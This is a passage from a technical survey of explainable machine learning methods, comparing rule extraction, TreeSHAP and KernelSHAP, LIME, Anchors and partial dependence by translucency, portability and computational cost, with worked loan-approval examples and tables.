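An explanation needs to be short as well as able to represent a wide range of functions, since otherwise the best explanation would be a copy of the model. Al Iqbal's extraction method builds rules for each neuron and substitutes them into one another until only the original inputs remain. He conceded that the result would be as incomprehensible as the network and added a step to simplify the logic. Fumagalli and colleagues similarly note that the full decomposition is hard to interpret because it has exponentially many terms.

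The table compares two forms of explanation that can both represent any function of yes/no features. Which form is shorter depends on the model. The sizes are for the smallest exact explanation in each form and assume that all combinations of feature values are equally likely.

| Model | Leaves in the tree | Non-zero terms in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or C | 4 | 8 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 4 | 2 |
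| Average of ten features | 1,024 | 11 |
| Whether the number of ones among ten features is odd | 1,024 | 2 |

The tree describes the loan model most compactly but does much worse on the average, because all ten features always matter and every path has to test them all. The last row shows that counting terms can mislead, since a single ten-way interaction is short to write but few people could use it to predict anything. Whether people understand a short rule better than a short list of weights is a question for user studies.

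A fairer comparison limits each form of explanation to a size that someone would read. Suppose a tree can have at most eight leaves and a weighted sum at most ten weights. On the loan model, the tree is exact and the sum explains 11/15 of the variance. On the average of ten features, the sum is exact and the tree explains 3/10. A bank that knows its model mostly adds up points therefore loses little by using a weighted sum. If the model contains exceptions and alternative grounds, the bank is better off with rules.

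### Which questions each method can answer

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean, which summarise a dataset for one purpose and are useless for others. It recommends that researchers state which question a method is meant to answer. The questions for the six methods are roughly those below, assuming that trees and rule lists are the model itself or match it exactly.

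| Method | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | What would the model decide for any given applicant, including this one with a changed answer? | How much did each feature contribute, without further calculation? |
| Rule list | Which rule decided this case? | What does a later rule mean when read without the earlier ones? |
| Partial dependence | How does the average output change as one feature changes? | Does a flat curve mean that the feature has no effect on anyone? |
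| LIME | Which features push the output up or down near this input, according to a linear fit? | Is one feature enough by itself, or does it need another? |
| SHAP | How does the gap between this output and the average divide among the features? | What happens to the output if this applicant changes one feature? |
| Anchors | Which conditions are enough to keep this prediction almost always? | Are there other sufficient grounds, and what would overturn the decision? |

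## Translucency: how much of the model's inside a method uses

Translucency is how much of a model's inside an interpretation method uses. LIME and Anchors need only the model's outputs, while other methods read its weights, the activity of its hidden units or the counts of training cases stored in its trees. Al Iqbal considers translucency the most important of the 1995 criteria because it defines the approach an algorithm takes.

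### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods

El Mekkaoui and colleagues define three classes of rule extraction. A decompositional method finds rules for each hidden and output unit of a network, then merges them into rules from inputs to outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. An eclectic method examines the units but produces rules that link inputs to outputs directly.

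To illustrate the difference, suppose a network has one unit, which computes A + B + 2C and approves the loan if the total exceeds 1.5. This reproduces the model "(A and B) or C". A decompositional algorithm of the "subset" type reads the weights and looks for sets of inputs that are enough to switch the unit on. C alone contributes 2, which gives the rule "if C, approve". A and B each fall short alone but reach 2 together, which gives "if A and B, approve". A pedagogical algorithm ignores the weights, submits the eight kinds of applicant to the network, records the decisions and fits rules to them.

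In larger networks, the subset algorithm has more sets of inputs to check, up to $2^n$ for a unit with $n$ yes/no inputs. It also has to treat every hidden unit as either on or off, although most take values in between. A pedagogical algorithm avoids both problems, but it can only sample a large network's inputs and may miss behaviour between the samples.

Some methods are hard to classify. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun tested a proposed rule by trying to contradict it. For "if C, approve", his method would set C to 1, let A and B take any values from 0 to 1, assume that the network rejects, and pass these intervals through the weights. The total is at least 2, so rejection is impossible and the rule holds. The method needs every weight but never makes rules for single units. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) call it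 pedagogical in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it eclectic, which fits their definitions better.

The rules from Thrun's method also provably hold for the whole region they describe. Queries can't guarantee this when inputs are continuous, because no finite number of them can exclude an exception between the tested points. But the method needed many rules, and for a network that modelled a robot arm, 10,000 of them covered only 84.4% of the input space.

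### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

TREPAN, the surrogate tree of Craven and Shavlik, is purely pedagogical. It starts with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces one leaf with a test. To pick the leaf $n$ it uses the score

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\bigr),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those for which the leaf gives the network's class. In other words, TREPAN works next on the leaf that accounts for the most disagreement. On the loan model, a single leaf that always approves has a score of 3/8. After a test on C, the leaf for applicants with a guarantor scores 0, because the model approves all of them. The other leaf receives half the applicants and is right about three quarters of them, so it scores 1/8 and TREPAN expands it next.

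To choose a test at a leaf, TREPAN generates extra inputs that satisfy all the earlier tests on the path to that leaf. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so the generated inputs can combine values that rarely occur together. TREPAN then takes the best test on one feature and tries to improve it by adding conditions, which can produce an M-of-N test such as "at least two of these three". It stops expanding a leaf once its queries indicate that almost all inputs there very likely get the same class, or once the tree reaches a size limit.

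Craven and Shavlik tested it on heart disease, voting in the US Congress and two DNA sequence tasks. The networks had one hidden layer with at most 40 units, and the trees had at most 15 tests. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard algorithm, to train ordinary trees on the original data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
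| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees predicted better than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA they were also much smaller, with an average of 10 tests compared with 155 for C4.5's. On promoters, however, the tree matched the true class more often than it matched the network, which is a weakness if the tree is meant to explain the network.

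### ECLAIRE: working through the hidden layers

ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published in 2021, is a decompositional algorithm for networks with many layers. It treats each hidden layer separately:

1. Run the training cases through the network, and record the layer's activations and the network's final class for each case.
2. Learn rules that predict the class from the activations, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.5 and unit 7 is below 0.2, class 1".
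3. For each of these rules, mark the training cases that meet its conditions, and learn new rules that predict the mark from the original input features.
4. Replace the conditions on hidden units with the new conditions on inputs.

The rules from all layers then vote on each prediction. Two earlier algorithms, DeepRED and REM-D, worked backwards from the output and rewrote each condition in terms of the layer before it. The number of combinations multiplied with every layer, so the running time grew exponentially. ECLAIRE avoids this by replacing all of a rule's conditions at once with conditions on the inputs.

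Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a pedagogical baseline that learned rules from the training cases after relabelling them with the network's predicted classes. The table gives each method's average fidelity and number of rules.

| Task | Baseline fidelity | Baseline rules | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two features high, eight irrelevant | 53.0% | 1 | 91.4% | 87 |
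| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0% | 22 | 94.7% | 48 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3% | 13 | 89.4% | 30 |
| MAGIC particle data | 85.4% | 58 | 87.4% | 396 |
| MiniBooNE particle data | 94.1% | 151 | 94.6% | 1,485 |
| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3% | 468 | 55.7% | 1,219 |

ECLAIRE beat the baseline by a large margin only on the task in the top row. No single feature helps predict the class in that task, so the baseline found no useful split and returned one default answer. ECLAIRE could use the hidden layers, which had already combined the two relevant features. On four other tasks it gained two points or less, with at least twice as many rules, and on letters it did worse than the baseline. A variant that also learned rules directly from the inputs reached 64.7% on letters, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe this variant as eclectic.

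The comparison is better read as evidence that hidden layers helped when the method had a fixed set of cases. It doesn't show that queries were insufficient, because the baseline never submitted a new input. On the artificial task, a method that could query the network freely could take one case, change its ten features one at a time, and find that only two of them ever reverse the output.

### What followed

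Neither algorithm was tested on a network close to the size of today's large models. ECLAIRE's deepest test network had five hidden layers of at most 128 units each. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a decline in rule extraction after the 1990s and a recent revival, alongside growing interest in feature attribution. Attribution methods show the same division, since some pass a signal backwards through a network's layers and so need its internals, while LIME and the original SHAP change the inputs and record the outputs. "Model-agnostic" has largely replaced the term "pedagogical", and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) explicitly links the two.

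### SHAP with and without access to the tree

Comparing SHAP's algorithms with each other is more controlled than comparing TREPAN with ECLAIRE, because SHAP's algorithms all return the same kind of explanation. They differ in their access to the model's internals and in how they estimate $v(S)$, the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known.

If features depend on one another, there are two ways to define that average. The conditional version, used in the earlier definition of $v(S)$, averages over people who share the known values. The interventional, or marginal, version keeps the known values and fills in the others from the whole population, which gives $E[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$. The two agree on the loan model because its features are independent. The conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

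KernelSHAP, the query-only algorithm, keeps the applicant's values for some features, fills in the rest from background data, and records the model's output. It repeats this for many sets of features, then fits a linear model, weighting the sets so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), KernelSHAP's stated target is the conditional average, but filling in features this way estimates the interventional average.

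TreeSHAP has two variants. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives pseudocode for the interventional variant, which compares the applicant with one background row at a time. It follows both down the tree, and where they would take different branches, it explores both branches and records which feature separated them. For example, in the loan tree that tests C, then A, then B, an applicant with all three advantages separates at C from a background applicant with only low debt. The first applicant's branch leads to approval. On the other branch they separate again at A, where the first applicant's value leads to approval and the background value to rejection. Either the guarantor or the job is therefore enough to change the decision, so each gets 1/2. Averaging the results with each of the eight kinds of applicant as the background row gives 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24, the Shapley values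 found earlier.

The path-dependent variant needs no background data. If the tree $T$ starts with a test on feature $i$, it computes

$$v(S;T) = \begin{cases} v(S;T_x) & \text{if } i \in S,\\[4pt] \dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v(S;T_L) + \dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v(S;T_R) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T_L$ and $T_R$ are the two subtrees, $T_x$ is the one on the applicant's side, and $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of training cases that went each way, out of $n$. If the splitting feature is known, the calculation follows the applicant's branch. If it is unknown, the calculation averages both branches, weighted by their shares of the training cases. This was intended to give the conditional average, but *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that it implicitly assumes the splitting features are independent of the others, which is often false.

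### Two trees that compute the same function

A good way to test these variants is to explain two models that have different structures but give the same output for every input. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with two trees, one that tests $x_1$ first and one that tests $x_2$ first. Both return 10 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Of 2,500 cases, 500 have both low, 1,500 have both high, and each mixed combination has 250, so the average output is 7.

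Consider a case with both features low. In the tree that starts with $x_1$, knowing only $x_1$ leads to a branch with 500 cases at 10 and 250 at −5, an average of 5. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves the first test open. The path-dependent variant then follows both branches with weights 0.3 and 0.7, reaches 10 in one and −5 in the other, and gets −0.5. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(10-(-0.5)) + (5-7)\bigr] = 4.25.$$

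| Calculation | $v$, only $x_1$ known | $v$, only $x_2$ known | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests $x_1$ first | 5 | −0.5 | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests $x_2$ first | −0.5 | 5 | −1.25 | 4.25 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional, either tree | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The path-dependent variant gives $x_1$ a positive value for one tree and a negative value for the other. The table shows that this happens because the variant uses the conditional average for the feature at the top of each tree and the interventional average for the other feature, so its result matches neither definition. Liu and colleagues prove that this error can remain however large the sample is.

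*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which training could easily produce either of two trees for the same model. The model returns 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. Otherwise it returns 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if it is positive. A tree can test either feature first, and they chose the data so that both tests separate the outcomes almost equally well. When $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive, which is 27% of the data, the path-dependent values are about −0.49 for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_2$ in the tree that tests $x_2$ first. In the other tree they are −0.29 and −0.45, so the order of the features reverses. The interventional values are −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees.

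Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of path-dependent weighting on 35 real regression datasets, using models made of many trees. The importance of latitude for Californian house prices was 43% lower than in the exact interventional calculation. For slugging percentage in a baseball dataset, the difference was only 3%. The problem is therefore serious in some ordinary models but not all.

Interventional TreeSHAP also reads a tree's internals but avoids this problem, giving the same values for both trees. Filom and colleagues calculate interventional values without any background data for oblivious trees, in which all the tests at one level use the same feature and threshold. The leaves of such a tree form a complete grid, so the case counts stored in them are enough for the calculation. Both trees in the table above are oblivious, and their leaf counts give the share of cases with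 a low $x_2$ (30%), which the correct calculation needs.

### Should an explanation depend on structure that never affects the output?

Implementation invariance requires that two models with the same output for every input get the same explanation. Filom and colleagues consider it desirable, and Liu and colleagues call the path-dependent variant's reliance on internals "concerning". This matters in lending, for example, because US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent values, a bank could change the stated reasons by rearranging its tree, without changing any decisions.

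The opposing view is that the mechanism itself is worth explaining. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways, and an engineer who wants to repair, shrink or retrain one of them needs to know how it works. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make the related argument that pedagogical methods waste the representations a network has learned in its layers. But their method, ECLAIRE, uses those representations only to find rules that relate inputs to outputs. Its final rules no longer refer to hidden units, so an engineer can learn little about the mechanism from them.

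Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. An explanation of what a model does should be the same for both trees, but an explanation of how it does it should differ. The path-dependent variant fails as either kind. It is meant to show what the model does by dividing a prediction among features, yet its values differ between the trees. It also doesn't show how the model works, since a reader can't tell from the value 4.25 which feature the tree tests first.

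### When the model is its own explanation

Molnar's textbook counts explanation methods based on interpretable models, such as linear regression, as highly translucent. The same reasoning would give decision trees and rule lists the top rating. This makes sense as a description of access, since reading a tree requires having all of it, but it is less clear which method the rating applies to. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) distinguishes using an interpretable model from fitting a surrogate and from generating an explanation for a black box. If a bank uses a tree to make its decisions, the only procedure is printing the tree, and no further method takes the model and returns a statement about it.

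A tree's translucency rating depends on how it was produced, so the same tree gets the opposite rating if it is a surrogate. TREPAN, for example, returns a tree but uses nothing inside the network, so its translucency is zero.

A tree that is the model also fails the equal-function test. The loan tree that starts with C approves the applicant with all three advantages because she has a guarantor. A tree that tests A, then B, and tests C only if one of them is missing computes the same function, but approves her because she has a stable job and low debt. Both reasons are true and exact readings of the model. An applicant who sees only her own path should therefore not take it as the only reason for the decision.

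### Ratings for the six methods

The table lists algorithms separately when they share a name. By definition, Friedman's partial dependence needs only queries to the model, but he also proposed a faster calculation for trees. This calculation uses the same weights as path-dependent TreeSHAP and has the same fault. "Yes" in the last column assumes the method uses the same samples for both models.

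| Method | What it uses | Translucency | Same explanation for models with identical outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or rule list as the model | The whole model | Full, but trivially | No |
| Decision tree or rule list as a query-based surrogate | Outputs | None | Yes |
| Partial dependence, standard calculation | Outputs | None | Yes |
| Partial dependence, Friedman's tree calculation | Tree structure and case counts | High | No |
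| LIME | Outputs | None | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | None | Yes |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Tree structure | High | Yes |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Tree structure and case counts | High | No |
| Anchors | Outputs | None | Yes |

### A merit or a fact about access?

Higher translucency is not better in itself. Internal access allowed Thrun to prove rules, helped ECLAIRE on a task where single features carry no information, and makes TreeSHAP fast. These benefits already count under other headings, such as fidelity or computing time, so a comparison that also awarded points for translucency would count them twice. Internal access can also do harm, as the path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP shows, and it usually limits which models a method can handle.

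Translucency is more useful when treated as a requirement that a user can or can't meet. The bank's staff can run any of these methods, but an outside auditor who is only allowed to submit applications can't run TreeSHAP on the bank's model. Researchers have shown that a model's owner can deceive methods that rely only on queries, which gives the auditor a reason to ask for more access.

Some methods need data as well as access to the model. KernelSHAP has no translucency but needs background data about other applicants, which a bank may be as unwilling to share as the model. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs the tree but no background data. Interventional TreeSHAP needs both, and its documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 background rows.

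## Portability: which models and data a method works with

Portability originally meant whether a rule-extraction technique also works with other neural networks and other ways of training them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a technique unconstrained if it works on the network as it is, and constrained if it requires changes to the network or a special way of training it. For example, a bank that already uses a trained network would have to train a new one to use a constrained technique, and the extracted rules would not explain the old network's decisions.

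Portability now usually refers to the range of models a method works with. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Molnar suggests that surrogate models may be the most portable kind of explanation. Molnar's example of low portability is methods that work only for recurrent neural networks, which process sequences step by step.

### The parts of portability

A method that accepts every model can still be useless for a particular task or kind of data. The checklist in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) has separate entries for the class of model, the task, the types of feature and any further assumptions. Seldon's *Introduction* to Alibi, a software library of explanation methods, also separates the model, the task and the data. The model output and extra material that a method requires are worth adding, because both often determine whether someone can use it.

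Portability depends on the prediction task. Anchors looks for conditions that keep a prediction the same, which makes sense if the prediction is "approve" or "reject". But if a model predicts a loss of $1,204 on a loan, almost any change to the inputs gives a slightly different figure, so someone would have to decide how large a difference counts as a change. Alibi offers Anchors for classification only.

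*XAI Method Properties* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) describes RISE, a method that researchers adapted from image classification to object detection. RISE explains a classifier by dimming random parts of an image and recording how the score for one class changes. Object detectors also return each object's position, so the adapted version, D-RISE, measures the change in the whole prediction.

Schwalbe and Finzel also point out that methods for classifiers often need a continuous score instead of the final class. Suppose a model approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.5, and one applicant has a probability of 0.9. LIME runs the model on slightly altered versions of her application, gets probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95, and fits weights to the differences. If the model returns only "approve" or "reject", every version is approved and all the weights are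 zero.

The extra material is often data. KernelSHAP needs background data and, according to Alibi's *Algorithm overview*, Anchors needs training data for tables.

### Is portability the reverse of translucency?

Schwalbe and Finzel treat portability and translucency as the same property. Molnar distinguishes them but argues that methods with low translucency are more portable because they treat the model as a black box. For example, KernelSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can be used with any predictive model, while TreeSHAP relies on the branches of decision trees and can't be used on a neural network.

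Neither Integrated Gradients nor partial dependence is more portable overall. Integrated Gradients needs the gradients of the model's output, which come from inside the model. Almost all modern neural networks have them, but a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) does not. Partial dependence needs only the model's outputs, so it works with both. However, the Alibi library offers partial dependence only for tables, while its version of Integrated Gradients covers classification and regression on tables, text and images.

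A method that doesn't use the model's internals may still work only with certain classes of model. Alibi includes several methods that search for a small change to the input that would alter the decision. Some of them only need to query the model, but they rely on its output changing smoothly with the input. A tree ensemble's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the split thresholds, so slopes estimated from nearby queries are mostly zero and can't guide the search.

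Portability originally referred to whether a method requires special training, and in that sense it is even more distinct from translucency. ECLAIRE is highly translucent because it reads every hidden layer of a network, yet none of its steps requires special training, so it is also unconstrained. Low translucency therefore guarantees less about portability than is usually claimed. It means that a method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the task, the data and the method's other assumptions can still limit where it works.

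### Units, altered inputs and features that vary alone

Someone must define the parts of the input that LIME will remove. Its standard software uses words for text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, for images. This choice affects what the explanation can show. If a photograph's segmentation puts a dog and its lead in one patch, they share a single weight, so a reader can't tell which of them the model used.

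Anchors needs a way to generate altered inputs that still meet a rule's conditions. For tables, Alibi keeps the values named in the rule and takes the others from the dataset. For text, it can use a language model to fill in the remaining words, and for images it replaces the other patches with their average colour or with part of another image.

The choice of generator can change the anchor. For example, a classifier might label a review positive if it contains "good" and does not contain "not". For the review "good food", a generator that only deletes words never adds "not", so the rule "good" has a precision of 1. If a language model generates the versions instead and writes "not good" in a tenth of them, the precision falls to 0.9, below the usual threshold of 0.95, and the rule no longer qualifies as an anchor.

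Partial dependence needs a feature that means the same thing in every row. Income does, but the tenth word of a letter or the top-left pixel of a photograph does not. Even in a table, changing some features alone produces impossible rows. For example, setting every applicant's age to 20 leaves some 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience.

### When a model-agnostic method isn't

Sokol and Flach warn that a method's theoretical guarantees can be lost in its implementation, or for a particular application or dataset. Sokol adds in *Taxonomy of Explainable ML* that a claim about a model-agnostic method may not hold for every black-box model. Better code can fix the first problem but not always the second.

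Sokol and Flach use LIME as an example. Their fact sheet lists it as working with any predictive model, but they note that the official software requires classifiers to return probabilities because it fits a linear regression. A user could get around this by coding the labels as 0 and 1, but might then get the all-zero weights described above.

The software also sorts numeric features into bins by default. To query the model, it replaces each bin with a number drawn at random from that bin. Suppose an applicant earns $31,000, the bin runs from $20,000 to $40,000, and the model rejects anyone who earns less than $30,000. Half of the versions meant to keep her income unchanged will then fall below the threshold. The same procedure would cause much less trouble for a model that responds gradually to income.

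Software can also be less portable than the method it implements. For example, Alibi offers KernelSHAP only for tabular data, although the method also works on text once someone has chosen which units of the text to hide.

### A language model behind a paid interface

Large language models, which take and produce text, are a hard test of these claims. Suppose a bank describes each applicant in a prompt, sends it to another company's model and pays for every reply. The bank can't see the model's weights or gradients, so it can't use Integrated Gradients. It could in principle use LIME or SHAP, but it would have to make several decisions first.

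Applying feature attribution to a language model requires deciding what to treat as a feature. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) wrote rows of financial tables into prompts, so they had ready-made features, with 21 named ones for each loan application. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) asked a model which disease best explained a list of symptoms, and treated each symptom as a feature. Ordinary prose has no such list of features. For questions about a passage, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) first scores whole sentences and then the words of the top-ranked sentence. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the right unit could be anything from a fragment of a word to a document.

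LIME and SHAP also need a number to explain, but the interface returns text. AlMarri and colleagues asked the model to state its estimated probability of repayment. *LAMP* (2025) uses the same workaround to run LIME. Naudot and colleagues instead used a small language model to convert the replies to the original and shortened prompts into vectors, then calculated their cosine similarity. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compares the replies by their weighted word counts. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls such conversions to a number "scalarizers" and tests several, including the log probability of the original output.

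The choice of number changes what the method explains. The probability a model writes in its reply may differ from how often it would approve the applicant if asked many times. A similarity score measures how much the reply changed, which may have little to do with the decision. For example, "the loan should be approved" and "the loan should not be approved" differ by one word, while two approvals can share almost no words.

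The number of calls depends on the method and the number of features. AlMarri and colleagues revealed the 21 features one at a time in four random orders, filling in hidden features from five typical cases. This takes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls for one applicant. They ran open models on their own machines but used only the written replies, so a paid interface would require the same number of calls.

| Study and method | Features | Calls per explanation |
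|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues, SHAP with four random orders | 21 | 440 |
| AlMarri and colleagues, their estimate for KernelSHAP | 21 | 2,205 |
| Naudot and colleagues, exact Shapley values, reusing replies | 10 | 1,024 |
| Naudot and colleagues, exact Shapley values, a new reply each time | 10 | 10,240 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues, LIME or KernelSHAP | Varies | 1,000 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculated that 50 explanations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would take 50,000 calls and cost over $100, or about $2 each, which they call impractical. That is a lot for their example, shortening a prompt to save money, because each explanation costs as much as a thousand ordinary replies, but it is not much to explain a refused mortgage. Naudot and colleagues add that calls cost more with models that reason at length before answering.

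Random replies can also stop SHAP's values from adding up to the full change in the output. The proof that they add up requires each intermediate output to appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that the two cancel. With two features, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 the first time it receives only the applicant's job and 0.6 the second time. The total is then off by half the difference, or 0.05. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing the first reply for each set of features and reusing it, though they acknowledge that this makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging many replies reduces the noise but requires more calls, and the total still isn't exact if each average uses new replies.

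### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Several recent methods avoid most of the calls by computing the explanation on another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues first test on a sample of inputs whether a cheap model's explanations achieve at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed on the expensive model. Then, for each new input, they check that both models give the same answer before using the cheap model's explanation. Across 12 language models, this reduced costs by 88.2% while keeping fidelity above 90%.

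Checking single inputs would not be enough. A model that approves if "A and B" gives the same answer as our loan model, "(A and B) or C", for the applicant with all three advantages, but its explanation would leave out C, the guarantor. The test on the sample is meant to catch such differences, though only on average.

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, keep the closed model's reply and use a smaller open model to calculate the reply's probability when parts of the prompt are hidden. The closed model's interface might not provide this probability. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate to score how well prompts and replies fit together. Once trained, the surrogate can explain a reply without any calls to the closed model. In all three cases, the bank can get an explanation at a reasonable price, but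 it has to trust that the substitute resembles the closed model.

Asking the language model itself which features matter takes the least computation. AlMarri and colleagues asked four small open models whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect. When the models were also asked for a brief reason, their answers matched the direction found by SHAP for between 29% and 57% of features on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Larger models may do better, but these results don't justify skipping the repeated queries that SHAP needs.

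### Running on a model and working well on it

A method may run on two models without errors but be informative about only one. For example, a simple gradient method that multiplies a model's slope by the input runs on any differentiable model. For $f(x) = x$ at $x = 1$, it gives 1, exactly the change in output since $x = 0$. Sarpong and Commey show that for $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, it gives only 0.034, although the output rises by about 0.993 over the same interval, because the curve is almost flat at $x = 1$. Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993 because it adds up the slopes from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$.

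Query-only methods have a similar weakness when their altered inputs don't resemble real ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that a model never trained on such inputs can only extrapolate, so its outputs may reveal little about its normal behaviour. This is hard to avoid with text, since removing words at random often leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) calls generating altered texts a central bottleneck and uses a language model to write fluent replacements. The explanation then depends on a second language model, as it does when Anchors uses one.

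"Model-agnostic" is therefore a claim about which models a method accepts. Whether it explains them equally well is a question for experiments.

### Ratings for the six methods

In the table, "high" means that a method's requirements rarely rule it out, and "low" means that they often do. The ratings cover only whether the method runs.

| Method | Model class | Task | Data type | Output required | Extra material |
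|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or rule list as the model | Low: only itself | High: classes or numbers | Medium: mainly tables | High: none, one reads the model | High: none |
| Decision tree or rule list as a surrogate | High: any | High: classes or numbers | Medium: mainly tables | High: label or number | Medium: inputs to query |
| Partial dependence | High: any | High: classes or numbers | Low: tables | Medium: preferably a number | Medium: rows of data |
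| LIME | High: any | High: classes or numbers | High: tables, text, images | Medium: a number, usually a probability | Medium: units to remove and a way to alter them |
| KernelSHAP | High: any | High: classes or numbers | High: tables, others with chosen units | Medium: preferably a number | Medium: background data or another way to hide features |
| TreeSHAP | Low: trees and their ensembles | High: classes or numbers | Low: tables | High: none, it reads the trees | Medium: background data for one variant |
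| Anchors | High: any classifier | Low: classification | High: tables, text, images | High: label | Low: a generator for each data type |

An overall portability score would hide differences that matter to users. If a supplier's model returns only "approve" or "reject", Anchors and a surrogate tree work as intended, but LIME and KernelSHAP lack the information that probabilities would provide. A bank that has a tree ensemble on its own computers can use TreeSHAP. It benefits from KernelSHAP's wider range only if it wants to compare the ensemble with another kind of model.

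## Algorithmic complexity: what an explanation costs to compute

TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP can give the same Shapley values for a tree ensemble while requiring very different amounts of computation. Algorithmic complexity describes this difference. It can be measured in several units, and a method that looks efficient in one can look inefficient in another.

### Calls, steps and seconds

A model call is one run of the model on one input. For methods that only query the model, calls usually account for most of the computation. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which divides the difference between two bank forecasts among their inputs, estimates KernelSHAP's running time as roughly the number of sampled feature sets multiplied by the time for one forecast. TreeSHAP uses the trees directly and makes no model calls, so its complexity is better measured in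 arithmetic steps.

Users notice how long an explanation takes, but that time also depends on the hardware, the code and how many inputs the computer processes at once. Suppose LIME queries a model on 5,000 altered versions of an application, one at a time. The queries take five milliseconds in total if the model answers each in a microsecond, and about 83 minutes if it answers each in a second.

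Complexity formulas usually describe the worst case, and many models require less computation. A model with 30 features may use only three of them. Computing its exact Shapley values then requires evaluating eight feature sets instead of about a billion, provided the method can identify those three.

The amount of computation also depends on whether the user wants the exact answer or an estimate. A fair comparison of two estimation methods uses the same permitted error and the same probability of staying within it for both, because almost any sampling method is fast if its answers can be far off.

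### Partial dependence and LIME

Partial dependence runs the model on every row of a dataset for every value on a grid. With 1,000 rows and 20 grid points, that is 20,000 calls per feature, or 400,000 for 20 features. A joint plot of two features needs 20 × 20 grid points, so it takes 400,000 calls.

Using fewer rows takes less computation but makes the curve less precise. For a model that returns 0 or 1, the standard error of each point on the curve is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.016 with 1,000 rows and 0.05 with 100. A bank could accept the larger error for C (a guarantor) in the loan model, where the curve rises from 1/4 to 1, but not for a feature whose curve changes by only 0.03.

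LIME calls the model once for each of $S$ altered versions of the input, then fits a regression in about $Sd^2$ steps for $d$ features. With 5,000 versions and 20 features, the regression takes around two million steps, which is negligible on a modern computer. The user chooses $S$, so the number of calls doesn't have to grow with $d$. However, with more features and the same $S$, the regression has more weights to estimate, and they vary more from run to run.

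### What extra calls buy: EXPLAIN and IME

EXPLAIN, which hides one feature at a time, is among the cheapest attribution methods. If feature $i$ can take the values $a_1, \dots, a_m$, its contribution is

$$f(x) - \sum_{s=1}^{m} P(a_s)\, f(x \text{ with } x_i = a_s).$$

The method calls the model once for each value of each feature, so twenty features with five values each need about 100 calls. For numeric features, Robnik-Šikonja divides the range into intervals and uses their midpoints as the values.

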